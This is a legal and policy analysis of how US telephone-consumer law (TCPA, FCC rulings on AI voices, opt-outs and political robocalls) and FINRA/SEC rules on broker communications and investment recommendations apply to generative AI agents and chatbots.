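Declaratory rulings carry less weight in lawsuits than they used to. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, ending a 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of unclear words. In cases about telephone calls, one obstacle to doing so remained. The Hobbs Act gives federal appeals courts exclusive power to determine the validity of FCC orders, and many trial judges had concluded that they had to follow any order that had not been overturned on appeal.

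The Supreme Court removed that obstacle a year later in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. A clinic had sued McKesson, a health-care company, over unsolicited faxes. During the case, the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act did not cover faxes that arrive through an online service, and the trial judge followed the ruling. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the judge should have interpreted the Act independently, respecting the agency's view without being bound by it. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that a party who could have promptly challenged an order on appeal should not be able to attack it years later in another court.

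Courts also rejected the FCC's reading of the Act in two other decisions. A few months before *McLaughlin*, an appeals court struck down an FCC rule that would have required a separate consent for each seller and confined calls to subjects related to that consent, because the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent" includes no such limits. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) removed the rule's text. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the FCC also regards text messages as calls, but in August 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that texts are not "telephone calls" under the part of the Act that lets people sue over do-not-call violations, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026).

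A judge who read the Act afresh would probably agree with the FCC about generative agents on cellphones. A voice that software produces is artificial in the everyday sense, and the Act has no exception for software that responds to the person called. The position on home telephones is a little less secure, because that provision restricts using the voice "to deliver a message". A defendant could argue that an agent that mostly listens and replies is holding a conversation rather than delivering a message. That argument would help a survey or customer-service call more than a sales call, which nearly always contains a message.

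The requirement for a signed agreement is more open to legal challenge. A company with a recording of a customer saying "yes, your assistant can call me about that" could argue that this is prior express consent and that the Act requires nothing more. The disclosure proposal would face the same problem if the FCC revived it, since a requirement that consent mention AI looks a lot like the limits that the appeals court struck down. The exemptions are easier to defend because Congress expressly authorized the FCC to create them.

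No American court appears to have decided whether an AI voice that converses is artificial under the Act, but cases that might produce an answer are being filed. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas that accuses a Michigan-based law firm and two affiliates of using AI-generated telemarketing to find clients.

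Inbound calls are a separate matter, because the Act restricts only calls that a caller makes or initiates. The FCC confirmed in its 2024 proposal that the requirements do not extend to technology that answers the telephone. A bank can therefore put a generative agent on its customer line without asking anyone's consent under this Act, and needs consent as soon as the same agent, with the same voice and instructions, rings a customer back. (A customer who asked for the call has presumably given it.)

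An AI agent that answers calls is still subject to other laws. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a federal judge in California in August 2025 allowed a customer who had called a Domino's restaurant to sue the supplier of the AI assistant that took the call. The customer claimed that the supplier had listened in without permission, in violation of the state's wiretapping law. This claim did not depend on whether the voice was artificial.

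### Opting out of a call that can understand you

Since 2015 the FCC had allowed people to withdraw consent in any reasonable manner that made the wish clear, and a business could not require them to use its own procedure. Someone who told a caller "please don't ring again" had revoked consent, whether or not the caller had a system for recording it.

An FCC order released on 1 October 2026 (FCC 26-67) changed this with effect from 25 November. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, sets out the terms. A caller may now make one of three methods the only way to opt out: an automated voice or key-press mechanism during the call, a standard word such as "stop" or "unsubscribe" in reply to a text, or a website or telephone number provided for opt-outs. The caller must clearly disclose the chosen method on the call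 or in the text, and need not process requests made any other way. A caller who chooses none of these methods must still accept any reasonable opt-out request.

The reasons appear in the FCC's September draft, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). Businesses said they had to pay staff to interpret free-form requests, which caused delays and mistakes. One trade group accused some litigants of deliberately using odd phrases that an automated system would miss, so that they could sue over the next call. The National Consumer Law Center, which usually opposes the industry, accepted exclusive methods as long as they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed.

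These reasons are fair for a recording that can detect only key presses, but they fit a generative agent badly. Suppose a lender's agent rings a borrower about a late payment and mentions at the start that pressing 9 will stop the calls. The borrower, who is driving, says "stop calling me". The agent recognizes the request and could record it immediately. Yet the order seems to let the lender ignore the request and ring again tomorrow, because the borrower did not press 9. Before 25 November, the same words would have ended the lender's permission to call.

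When a request is unclear, an AI agent can ask what the person meant, which a recording can't. A defender of the order could say that conversation is still more ambiguous than a key press, since "Stop calling me Robert" is a complaint about a name and not a request to end the calls. But a lender that trusts an agent to negotiate a repayment plan can hardly claim that it can't tell these requests apart. The FCC could have limited exclusive methods to systems that cannot understand speech. It could also have required any agent that holds a spoken conversation to accept a spoken refusal.

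In the draft, the FCC emphasised that the change does not affect the existing opt-out methods for telemarketing and exempted calls. A sales call in an artificial voice must still offer an automated voice or key-press opt-out mechanism, and telemarketers must still honour a person's request not to receive their calls. The change mainly affects informational calls, such as payment reminders and account notices. For these calls, the order also lets a caller treat an opt-out as covering only one category of call, so the borrower who does press 9 may still get calls from the lender about other matters.

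The FCC has asked for comments on further changes, with replies due on 28 December 2026. One question is whether to shorten the time callers have to act on a request, now at most ten business days. The American Bankers Association, the debt collectors' group ACA International and the National Consumer Law Center jointly suggested seven. Both periods are longer than an AI agent would need if it could update the list during the call.

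### Political calls

Under the rules described so far, political campaigns can call home telephones with an AI voice, within the three-call limit, but need consent to call cellphones with one. On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to waive the consent requirement before the midterm elections in November. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the group wanted the waiver to cover noncommercial political calls to cellphones in an artificial or prerecorded voice, "including an AI-generated voice". The bureau gave the public until 5 October to comment and until 19 October to reply.

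The group offered to accept limits on the number of calls and to provide opt-outs, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). It said that such calls would let campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate by reaching more people, and that the current rules are outdated and dampen free speech, according to Swenson's Associated Press article *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Its president asked for the treatment the FCC already gives to "package deliveries, bank accounts, and doctor's appointments".

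Political speech has stronger constitutional protection than a notice about a parcel, so the comparison with deliveries has some appeal. But people generally want to know where their parcel is, and the FCC justified those exemptions partly by how little the exempted calls intrude. A business could also challenge an exemption for political calls on the ground that it favours one kind of speech. In 2020 political consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down the whole ban on automated calls to cellphones as a violation of free speech. The Court found that Congress had favoured one kind of speech by exempting calls to collect government-backed debts, and it removed that exemption and kept the ban.

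The opponents worried more about timing and deception. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Swenson that approval so near the election would create "a huge opportunity for abuse". Laws against voter intimidation and some kinds of deception would still have applied, but Harper thought a waiver would weaken a major deterrent. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) argued for the National Consumer Law Center that voters would get more unwanted calls and more fakes of recognisable voices. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, warned of a "tsunami of robocalls" (quoted in Schenck, 2026, *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition*).

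A consent requirement makes a call without consent unlawful whatever the caller says, so nobody has to prove deception in the last days of a campaign. Deception is even harder to prove with a generative agent, which may tell each voter something different. The requirement would not have stopped the New Hampshire call, because its maker ignored the law.

The FCC would also have struggled to grant the request as a simple waiver. An agency can waive its own regulations, but the Act itself also bans these calls to cellphones, so the FCC would have had to use its power to create exemptions, which covers only calls that are free to the recipient. The bureau noted that the petition was styled as a request for a waiver but also sought an exemption.

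The FCC did not act before the election on 3 November, and the consent requirement apparently remained unchanged. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that an agency spokesperson had told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act on the petition.

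## Brokers' messages that a supervisor must approve before use

US brokerage law governs the words a customer receives, whereas telephone law depends on the voice the customer hears. A supervisor must read many of a broker's written messages before any customer does. This requirement comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whose rules are subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

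### Who has to read what

FINRA's Rule 2210, *Communications with the Public*, classifies written messages, on paper or electronic, by who receives them. Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days. A retail communication goes, or is available, to more than 25 in that period. An institutional communication goes only to institutions, such as government bodies, other brokerage firms and larger retirement plans. Everyone else is a retail investor, whether or not they have an account at the firm.

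An "appropriately qualified registered principal" must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A principal is a supervisor registered with FINRA, and the registration must cover the product. According to FINRA's FAQ, a principal registered only for mutual funds and variable insurance products cannot approve a message about a business development company, a type of fund that lends to businesses. The firm must keep a copy of each message with the principal's name and the approval date. The firm writes its own review procedures for correspondence and institutional messages, and these need not require anyone to read every message before use.

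Some retail communications do not need a supervisor's approval before use if the firm supervises them as it does correspondence. One exception covers posts on "an online interactive electronic forum", such as social media status updates. Another covers messages that make no financial or investment recommendation and do not otherwise promote the firm's products or services, such as a general comment on the day's market or a factual explanation of a retirement account. All messages, including these, must be fair and balanced and must not contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims.

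These arrangements suit paper, where a bad letter harms one client and a bad brochure can harm everyone who receives it.

### The twenty-sixth customer

Suppose a broker puts a generative AI chatbot on its website. Over twelve days, 25 customers ask it whether they could lose money in a bond fund, and a 26th asks on the thirteenth day. The chatbot correctly tells each of the first 25 that they could, because bond prices fall when interest rates rise, but it words the answer differently every time.

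If the broker had used a scripted chatbot, all 26 customers would have received identical text. That text would be one retail communication, and a principal could have approved it before the chatbot launched. FINRA treats spoken scripts the same way, so a sales script for seminars is a retail communication if a firm uses it with more than 25 retail investors within 30 days.

Because the agent writes each reply anew, the broker can argue that it sent 26 pieces of correspondence, each to one person. The legal analysis in Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* gives this some support. It classes an individual exchange with a chatbot as probably correspondence, and standard replies that reach more than 25 retail investors a month as probably retail communications. But if rewording is enough to make a reply individual, the 25-customer threshold never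 applies to a generative agent. The agent could then tell a million customers that bond funds cannot lose money, and no principal would have had to review the message first.

The 26 replies could instead be treated as one retail communication in 26 wordings. This fits the rule's purpose better but creates a timing problem. A principal had to approve the message before its first use, on day one, but it did not reach a 26th person until day thirteen. If the message's classification depends on how many people have received it, the deadline for approval passed before the requirement applied. The words "made available" may solve this problem, because a chatbot open to every visitor is arguably available to more than 25 people from the moment it opens. Approval would then be due before launch, when none of the replies existed and the principal could have read only the agent's instructions and some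 test conversations.

FINRA has a test for whether two versions of a message are the same, although it applies to a different duty. Firms must send certain retail communications to FINRA's advertising staff, but they need not send one again if they reuse it "without material change". In its answers, FINRA treats a new colour scheme, a layout for telephones and a fund's new name as immaterial. A generative agent, however, changes the sentences themselves. Adding "but they come back" to "prices can fall when rates rise" changes little of the wording, but it reassures the customer of something no broker can promise. Someone has to read the new version to know whether the change is material, and the customer will already have read it by then.

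The exception for messages that promote nothing has a similar defect. A plain account of how bond funds work needs no approval, but suppose the 19th reply promotes a product by ending with a remark that the broker's own bond fund charges less than most. If the 26 replies are a single communication, the exception now fails for all of them, including the 18 that customers have already seen. If they are separate, the 19th is correspondence and needs no prior approval anyway. The forum exception is not an obvious fit either. A chat is a live dialogue, which is how FINRA describes interactive content, but the exception covers what a firm posts on a forum, and a private chat window is hardly a forum.

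A broker could comply literally by having a principal read each reply before it goes out. At 50,000 replies a day and one minute per reply, this would take about 104 principals working eight hours without a break, and customers would have to wait for their replies. Brokers are more likely to have a principal approve the agent's instructions instead.

### The rules apply as they stand

FINRA added two answers on AI to its guidance on 10 May 2024. In one, it confirmed that firms are responsible for their communications whether a human or AI generates them. In the other, it said that chatbot messages may belong to any of the three classes, depending on "the nature and number of persons receiving" them, and that firms must supervise them accordingly. It did not explain how to count recipients when the wording changes from one recipient to the next.

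The answer on chatbots also covered the supervision of correspondence, which requires written review procedures suited to the firm's size and business. If these do not require someone to read every message before use, the firm must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and check afterwards that people follow them. Training works well when employees write the letters. With a generative agent, it can improve the work of the people who configure and monitor the agent, but it has no direct effect on the replies.

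Seven weeks later, FINRA issued *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) as a reminder, stating that it created no new requirements or interpretations and did not relieve firms of existing ones. FINRA intends its rules to be technology neutral, so they cover generative AI whether a firm built it, bought it, or got it as part of another product. A firm that uses AI to review employees' emails should have procedures that cover the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA also invited firms to request interpretations where its rules were ambiguous and to suggest how it might modernise them.

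The content standards work well when applied equally to messages written by people and by AI. A false promise about a bond fund misleads a customer whoever or whatever wrote it, and the firm is responsible either way. The approval requirement also applies regardless of who writes a message, but it works only if the message exists before the customer sees it. When generative AI writes a reply during a conversation, the principal has no text to read beforehand, and reminding firms that the rule still applies doesn't change that.

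### What FINRA tells firms about agents

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, covers AI agents that plan and act without predefined rules. FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards. Its advice was that firms "may wish to consider" storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, having people check the outputs, and restricting what agents can do.

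Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive vice president, followed with a blog post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, on the kinds of agent that firms had begun to explore, including conversational agents that deal with people in text or speech. He wrote that agents may lack the "transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". Ruppert was identifying an assumption built into FINRA's own rules, but the post didn't change them.

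FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, was more definite. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it recommended that firms give agents narrow access to their systems, keep them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, log their activity in detail and make clear who has authority to shut them down. These measures would limit the damage from a bad reply by the bond-fund chatbot. The chatbot could still mislead a customer, but it could not place the order, the log would show which customers had received the reply, and somebody could shut it down as a firm would withdraw a faulty brochure. None of the measures would have a qualified person review replies before customers see them.

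### The proposal of July 2026

In *Regulatory Notice 26-14*, published on 9 July 2026, FINRA accepted that reminders were not enough and acknowledged that pre-use approval of AI-generated retail communications "can be challenging". The class of a message depends on how widely it is sent and whether it recommends or promotes something, and AI produces messages quickly and in large numbers. FINRA had a similar difficulty with social media, where the rule requires approval for static posts but not for interactive ones. That distinction has become hard to apply because users can now comment on and share almost anything.

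FINRA proposed to replace the universal requirement with procedures, written by each firm, that determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size and structure, and be reasonably designed to ensure that messages meet the content standards. A firm that did not review everything beforehand would have to train its staff, document the training, monitor compliance and keep evidence that it had done so. The proposal is close to the existing regime for institutional communications. *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026), a post on the law firm Mayer Brown's blog Free Writings, called the proposal one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise the review of brokers' communications.

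FINRA listed eight factors for firms to weigh and said the list was not exhaustive. The table applies each one to the bond-fund chatbot.

| FINRA's factor | The bond-fund chatbot |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's familiarity with it | Low concern for an ordinary bond fund, higher if the customer asks about something exotic |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, including paid contributors and endorsers | No person prepared the reply |
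| Whether the message recommends or promotes anything | Unknown until the agent replies, unless the firm blocks such replies |
| Whether it promotes a product offered through an affiliate or other third party | Depends on which funds the agent may mention |
| Whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or individual | Almost always, since it answers one customer's question |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | "Charges less than most" is a comparison |
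| Medium and distribution method | Live chat, open to every visitor |
| History of problems with the product, service or method | None yet, because the chatbot is new |

The new standard's factor about the preparer still assumes a human author. For AI, FINRA suggests considering the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. That is sensible, but these people vouch for the agent's general behaviour and have usually not seen the reply in question. The current record-keeping rule also assumes a human author. When a principal has not approved a retail communication in advance, the firm must record the name of the person who prepared or distributed it. For a generated reply, the firm would have to decide whose name to enter.

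The proposal would still help with the bond-fund example, because a firm could sort messages by subject, which the system can usually identify before it writes an answer. A broker could let the agent explain in its own words how bond funds work, answer questions about the broker's own funds with fixed text that a principal has approved, and pass requests for recommendations to an employee. (If the agent does recommend an investment, a separate SEC standard, Regulation Best Interest, also applies.) The principal would then approve only text that already exists, on the subjects where approval matters most. The sorting will sometimes fail, because the agent can answer a general question with a sales pitch, so the firm would also need to check what the agent wrote.

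A good deal would stay the same:

- The content standards would not change, and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them.
- A principal would still have to approve research reports for retail investors before use, and any message before the firm files it with FINRA.
- Most filing duties would remain. FINRA would let firms file advertisements containing their own rankings or comparisons of investment funds within ten business days after first use instead of ten business days before it.
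- New firms would still have to file their widely distributed retail communications at least ten business days before use. The year in which this applies would start with the firm's first filing, not with its membership, because many firms now let months pass before they file anything.

New firms would still face the original problem because of their filing duty. If a new broker's public chatbot promotes a fund and its replies are retail communications, the broker must file each reply with FINRA ten business days before the chatbot writes it, unless an exclusion applies, such as the one for correspondence. So after the reform it would still matter whether 26 replies count as one message or 26, even though the answer would no longer determine whether a principal has to approve them.

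### What the filing figures show

FINRA supported the proposal with figures on the retail communications that firms had to file from 2023 to 2025. Its staff found that 24% of the 4,501 communications filed before first use were noncompliant, compared with 10% of the 172,898 filed after first use. Firms in their first year filed 1,295 of the 4,501, and 889 of those (69%) were noncompliant.

New firms explain the higher noncompliance rate among messages filed before use. Without their 1,295 filings, about 190 of the remaining 3,206 were noncompliant, or roughly 6%, which is lower than the rate for messages filed after use. FINRA takes the 69% as a sign that its first-year review is useful, which is reasonable, since inexperienced firms evidently make many mistakes that staff can point out.

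The figures also have implications for pre-use approval that FINRA did not discuss. A principal has to approve a message before the firm files it, so a principal had presumably approved nearly all of these 177,399 messages. FINRA's staff still faulted about one in ten, so human approval does not guarantee compliance. But "noncompliant" includes technical violations as well as seriously misleading claims, so that rate overstates how often approval let harmful messages through. The figures also leave out every draft that a principal rejected or corrected, so they don't show whether principals stopped 50,000 bad drafts in those three years, which would make approval very useful, or 500, which would make it mostly a formality.

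They are even weaker evidence about AI. FINRA did not record whether a person or a machine wrote each message. People probably wrote most of them, because only a quarter of member firms reported using generative AI by late 2026, twice the share of a year earlier, and the most common use in FINRA's 2026 report was summarising documents and extracting information from them. The sample also consists of finished messages that firms submitted, mainly advertisements for particular kinds of product, whereas a chat reply is a few sentences long and may never be filed. The 10% rate may therefore not apply to chat replies, where it would mean 5,000 bad ones out of 50,000 a day, because a brochure contains many more claims than a reply and any of them could be wrong. An agent's rate could be much lower than 10% or, if its instructions contained an error, much higher.

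In 2025 FINRA's staff took an average of 17 business days to review a message filed before use and 15 to review one filed afterwards, down from 40 and 38 in 2023. A chatbot that sends 50,000 replies each business day would send 750,000 during a 15-day review. FINRA's review therefore cannot replace a firm's own checks, even if the staff become faster.

### Approval, risk and control

Several commenters supported replacing mandatory approval. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, written by a senior advertising supervision principal, pointed to the growing volume of digital and technology-assisted content and argued that firms should be able to direct their reviewers to where they do the most good. *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* offered general support. The International Council for Derivative Trading concentrated on the factor about the preparer's qualifications,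 and disclosed that it issues credentials and would benefit from a rule that gave them weight. It is also unclear what credential a generative agent's reply could have.

The case against the change is that pre-use approval puts a named, qualified person on record as having approved a particular text. Under risk-based procedures, the firm that profits from a chatbot would also assess its risk, and FINRA would have to show afterwards that the assessment was unreasonable. Messages to retail investors would be supervised in much the same way as messages to institutions, which are usually better able to protect themselves. FINRA conceded that oversight of some communications might diminish, but it expected no material loss of protection because the content standards and the firm's responsibility would remain.

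This objection is strong for most advertising. A brochure exists before anyone sees it, a principal can read it in a few minutes, and the delay does little harm. The objection is much weaker for generated replies, because a broker can already argue that these are correspondence and need no prior approval. Under the proposal, that broker's customers would lose no protection and might gain some, because the broker could no longer rely on the number of recipients alone. FINRA could have kept universal approval for fixed text and applied the risk-based standard only to messages that a system composes on demand. Firms would have lost some of the flexibility they wanted for social media, but the relaxation would have been more closely limited to messages that are hard to approve in advance.

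In *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta, who works on model risk in quantitative finance and wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the main question is whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces its communications. Gupta rejects the choice between approval and risk-based supervision, saying the proposal is "being debated on the wrong axis". This is close to Ayres and Balkin's move from single outputs to the process behind them, and it describes the bond-fund problem better than any way of counting messages. A broker cannot approve replies that do not exist yet, but it can control which subjects the agent may discuss, which documents it draws on, who can change its instructions and what happens when a check fails.

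Control can serve as a legal test only if an examiner can verify it, and a clean run of test conversations is not enough. Many brokers will also buy their agents from suppliers who can change the underlying model, although under Notice 24-09 buying a tool does not reduce a firm's obligations. FINRA could base the test on its suggestions about logs, model versions, access and shutdown by making them mandatory. At present they are advice, and the proposed rule would require only reasonably designed procedures.

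Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September 2026. FINRA must next file a rule change with the SEC, and by early December it had apparently not done so. By late October, the SEC had approved a different amendment to Rule 2210, which allows brokers to share targeted returns with investors (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*). FINRA had filed that amendment in February. Universal pre-use approval therefore remains the rule, with its existing exceptions and 25-customer threshold.

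FINRA is reconsidering the principal's role elsewhere too. On the day it published Notice 26-14, it asked the SEC to let it drop a requirement that a principal approve late allocations of investment advisers' bulk orders, citing the limits of such approval in an automated environment. But in its December report, according to Almazora, it recommended that a principal approve every customer's subscription to a private credit fund in advance. Each subscription is a single application from a known customer, which a principal can read before the money moves.

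## Investment advice when no single moment is the recommendation

A broker's duty to give good advice begins with a recommendation. Telling a customer to buy a bond creates that duty, but explaining how bonds work does not. A human broker's recommendation was usually easy to find, because the broker called the customer and named a stock. A generative agent can lead a customer from a vague goal to a finished order in small steps, none of which looks much like a recommendation by itself.

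### Suitability and best interest

FINRA's suitability rule requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommended transaction or strategy suits the customer. The broker must base this on the customer's investment profile, which *2111. Suitability* defines to include age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, risk tolerance and anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-02* (2011), the recommendation must suit at least some investors as well as this customer, and a broker who controls an account must not trade it excessively.

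Since June 2020, the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) has set a stricter standard for brokers who recommend a securities transaction or strategy to a retail customer, and FINRA no longer applies its own rule to those recommendations. The broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs, and must reasonably conclude that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* adds that the broker should consider reasonably available alternatives, and that SEC staff judge the advice against the customer's profile at the time the broker gives it. The broker must also keep a record of the information it collects from the customer and gives them under the regulation.

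The SEC did not define "recommendation" in Regulation Best Interest. It pointed to existing interpretations instead, as Morgan Lewis' *What Regulation Best Interest Means for Retail Broker-Dealers* explains. Lee (2021), then an SEC commissioner, said the main factors were whether a customer could reasonably take the message as a "call to action" and whether it would likely sway the customer towards trading a particular security. She thought an open-ended test would let the regulation keep up with the industry.

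NASD, FINRA's predecessor, confirmed in *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001) that suitability applied to online messages. It said that the more closely a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation, and that a disclaimer cannot undo one. FINRA added in 2011 that it makes no difference whether a person or a computer program initiates the communication. The law on advice therefore stopped depending on a human speaker long before generative agents existed, but it still depends on someone being able to identify the recommendation and date it.

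### Twelve turns

Suppose a broker's AI assistant chats with an existing customer who has $80,000 in cash. The table shows its twelve replies and what the customer tells it.

| Turn | What the assistant does | Is this a recommendation? | What follows if the duty starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what the money is for, and learns that the customer will retire in seven years | No, it only gathers information | Nothing yet |
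| 2 | Asks about losses, and learns that the customer could accept 10% | No | Nothing yet |
| 3 | Explains how stock funds and bond funds differ | No, this is education | Nothing yet |
| 4 | Says that people seven years from retirement often hold 60% stocks and 40% bonds | Probably not, if the mix rests on accepted investment theory | The broker must justify a strategy, although it has named no fund |
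| 5 | Lists five funds that fit the customer's answers, all run by the broker | Quite likely | The record must show what else the broker considered |
| 6 | Compares the fees and past returns of two of them, A and B | Doubtful by itself | The record must explain the choice of these two |
| 7 | Remarks that B's smaller swings suit someone close to retirement | Very likely | The broker must justify B from two facts about the customer |
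| 8 | Says, when asked about waiting, that inflation erodes cash | Possibly, as a nudge to act now | The duty covers timing as well as the fund |
| 9 | Learns that the customer needs $30,000 for a roof in 18 months, and says many people keep such money in cash | Possibly, as advice to hold some back | The profile now includes a need for cash |
| 10 | Asks how much to invest, and the customer says all of it | No | The record contains a contradiction that the broker should resolve |
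| 11 | Drafts an order for $80,000 of Fund B and asks for confirmation | Yes, unless it merely writes down the customer's own choice | The broker must justify the full amount despite the roof |
| 12 | Places the order | No, it carries out an instruction | If nothing earlier counted, the broker owed no duty of care over the choice |

Turn 5 is the first strong candidate for a recommendation. In 2001 NASD excluded search tools from the definition of a recommendation where customers chose the criteria and the tool did not favour the firm's own picks. It included a tool that takes a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and then displays specific securities to buy. The assistant does much the same as the second tool, except that it collects the information through conversation.

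The test is objective, and a reasonable customer who hears at turn 7 that Fund B suits people like them will probably take it as a suggestion, even though nobody tells them to buy anything at that point.

The timing of the recommendation matters because the $30,000 roof expense came up only at turn 9. If the broker made the recommendation at turn 7, it did not yet know about the expense, but it had also not asked about cash needs, which is a separate failing. If it had asked at turn 2 and the customer had forgotten the roof, Fund B would have been a defensible choice at turn 7, and the broker could argue that the roof was irrelevant to advice it had already given. If the broker made the recommendation at turn 11, it knew about the roof and drafted the order anyway. If the fund is down 15% when the roofer's bill arrives, the customer will have to sell shares that cost about $35,300 to raise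 $30,000.

FINRA said in 2011 that several actions may together amount to a recommendation, which could allow a broker's duty to extend beyond a single moment. The broker would owe the duty from the first turn that could reasonably influence a purchase until the order went in. But FINRA insisted in the same notice that suitability still applies recommendation by recommendation, which is in tension with a continuous duty. A broker can respect both statements by treating every suggestive turn as a new recommendation, which software can do easily.

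Choosing only the last turn would not work, because some customers leave at turn 8. FINRA says in its answers on suitability that a broker's duty to an existing customer applies when the broker makes the recommendation, even if no trade follows. For someone without an account, the duty applies only if that person then trades through the broker or the broker is otherwise paid for the trade, but FINRA judges the advice by the circumstances when the broker gave it. An assistant open to the public cannot predict at turn 7 which visitors will open an account at turn 12, so it has to treat them all as future customers.

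FINRA also forbids brokers from guessing at information a customer declines to give. This rule is hard to apply to language models, which readily fill gaps. An agent might infer from "seven years to retirement" that the customer is about 60, when the customer is a 48-year-old firefighter.

Brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years, so the transcript will survive whichever turn counts as the recommendation. It would show that the assistant listed five funds but not why it passed over cheaper ones from other companies. FINRA's suitability rule doesn't generally require brokers to document their reasons, though FINRA warns that it is more concerned when the basis for a recommendation is neither evident nor documented. Investment advisers have their own record-keeping rule. Law360's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* (2026) reports that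 two trade groups asked the SEC in May to rewrite it, partly because AI generates so much more data.

### Publisher, adviser or neither

All of this assumes that a broker runs the assistant. In the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest*, a retail customer is someone who receives a recommendation from a broker, so the regulation does not protect a person who has the same conversation with a general-purpose chatbot.

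The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 might apply to an AI assistant even when no single message is a recommendation. It covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities. An adviser normally has to register and owes clients a fiduciary duty, which means putting their interests first throughout the relationship. SEC staff have long read "compensation" to include any economic benefit, so a monthly subscription that also pays for help with recipes and homework could qualify. It is harder to say whether a company that sells a general assistant is "in the business" of investment advice.

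The Act excludes publishers of genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after criminal convictions that included misappropriating a client's funds, but he kept selling investment newsletters. The Court let him continue. His newsletters recommended particular securities, but every subscriber received the same text, and the Court thought the exclusion applied as long as his dealings with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal". Three justices would have decided the case on free-speech grounds. Justice White, writing for them, contrasted a publisher with someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand".

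A general-purpose chatbot fits neither description well. Like Lowe, it addresses anyone who pays and manages no client portfolios. At turn 3 it is hardly different from a newsletter. By turn 7 it has asked about one person's retirement and matched a fund to the answers, and no other customer will receive the same words. The publisher's exclusion is then a weak defence. The company's better arguments are that it does not hold itself out as an investment adviser, and that the First Amendment protects answers to questions. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

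Until recently users still had to place the order with a broker themselves. Brokerage platforms now let customers connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts. In June 2026 Foster and Sherman (2026), senior Democrats on two House subcommittees, and five colleagues wrote to the SEC's chairman about this. They noted brokers' disclosures that the firms may not guarantee the suitability of an agent's output and do not supervise, monitor or audit the agents. They asked whether a customer's use of such an agent relieves the broker of any of its obligations, and when an agent or its developer would have to register.

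Under that arrangement, an AI company's agent conducts turns 1 to 10 of the twelve, and the broker receives a finished order for $80,000 of Fund B. The broker can say it took an order without making a recommendation, and the AI company can say it is neither a broker nor an adviser. If both are right, nobody owed the customer any care over the roof, even though the customer's experience was the same.

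### What the SEC has tried

The SEC's staff first addressed automated advice in February 2017, in guidance on robo-advisers, which are registered advisers that manage money by algorithm after a client fills in an online questionnaire. Staff asked whether the questions drew out enough information, whether clients could add context, and whether the system noticed inconsistent answers. A generative agent does well at letting clients add context, since they can do so at any time. It does worse at drawing out enough information, because it improvises its questions and may skip one. With a fixed questionnaire, a compliance officer can read it once and know what every client will have to answer.

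In July 2023 the commissioners proposed a more ambitious rule that would have required brokers and advisers to examine any technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, and to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. The duty would have covered interactions with investors whether or not they contained a recommendation. Under the proposal, the SEC could have challenged the list at turn 5, which contained only the broker's own funds, without first deciding whether it was a recommendation.

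In another respect, the proposal was too broad. Its definition of technology covered some ordinary spreadsheets, and firms objected that disclosure, the usual remedy for conflicts, would no longer be enough. At an SEC event in March 2025, Hester Peirce, a commissioner who had opposed the proposal, asked how the agency could avoid stifling innovation and "remain technologically agnostic" (Peirce, 2025). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Foster and Sherman want the agency to revisit the issues. If revived on the same terms, the rule would still bind only brokers and advisers, not the AI company in the split conversation.

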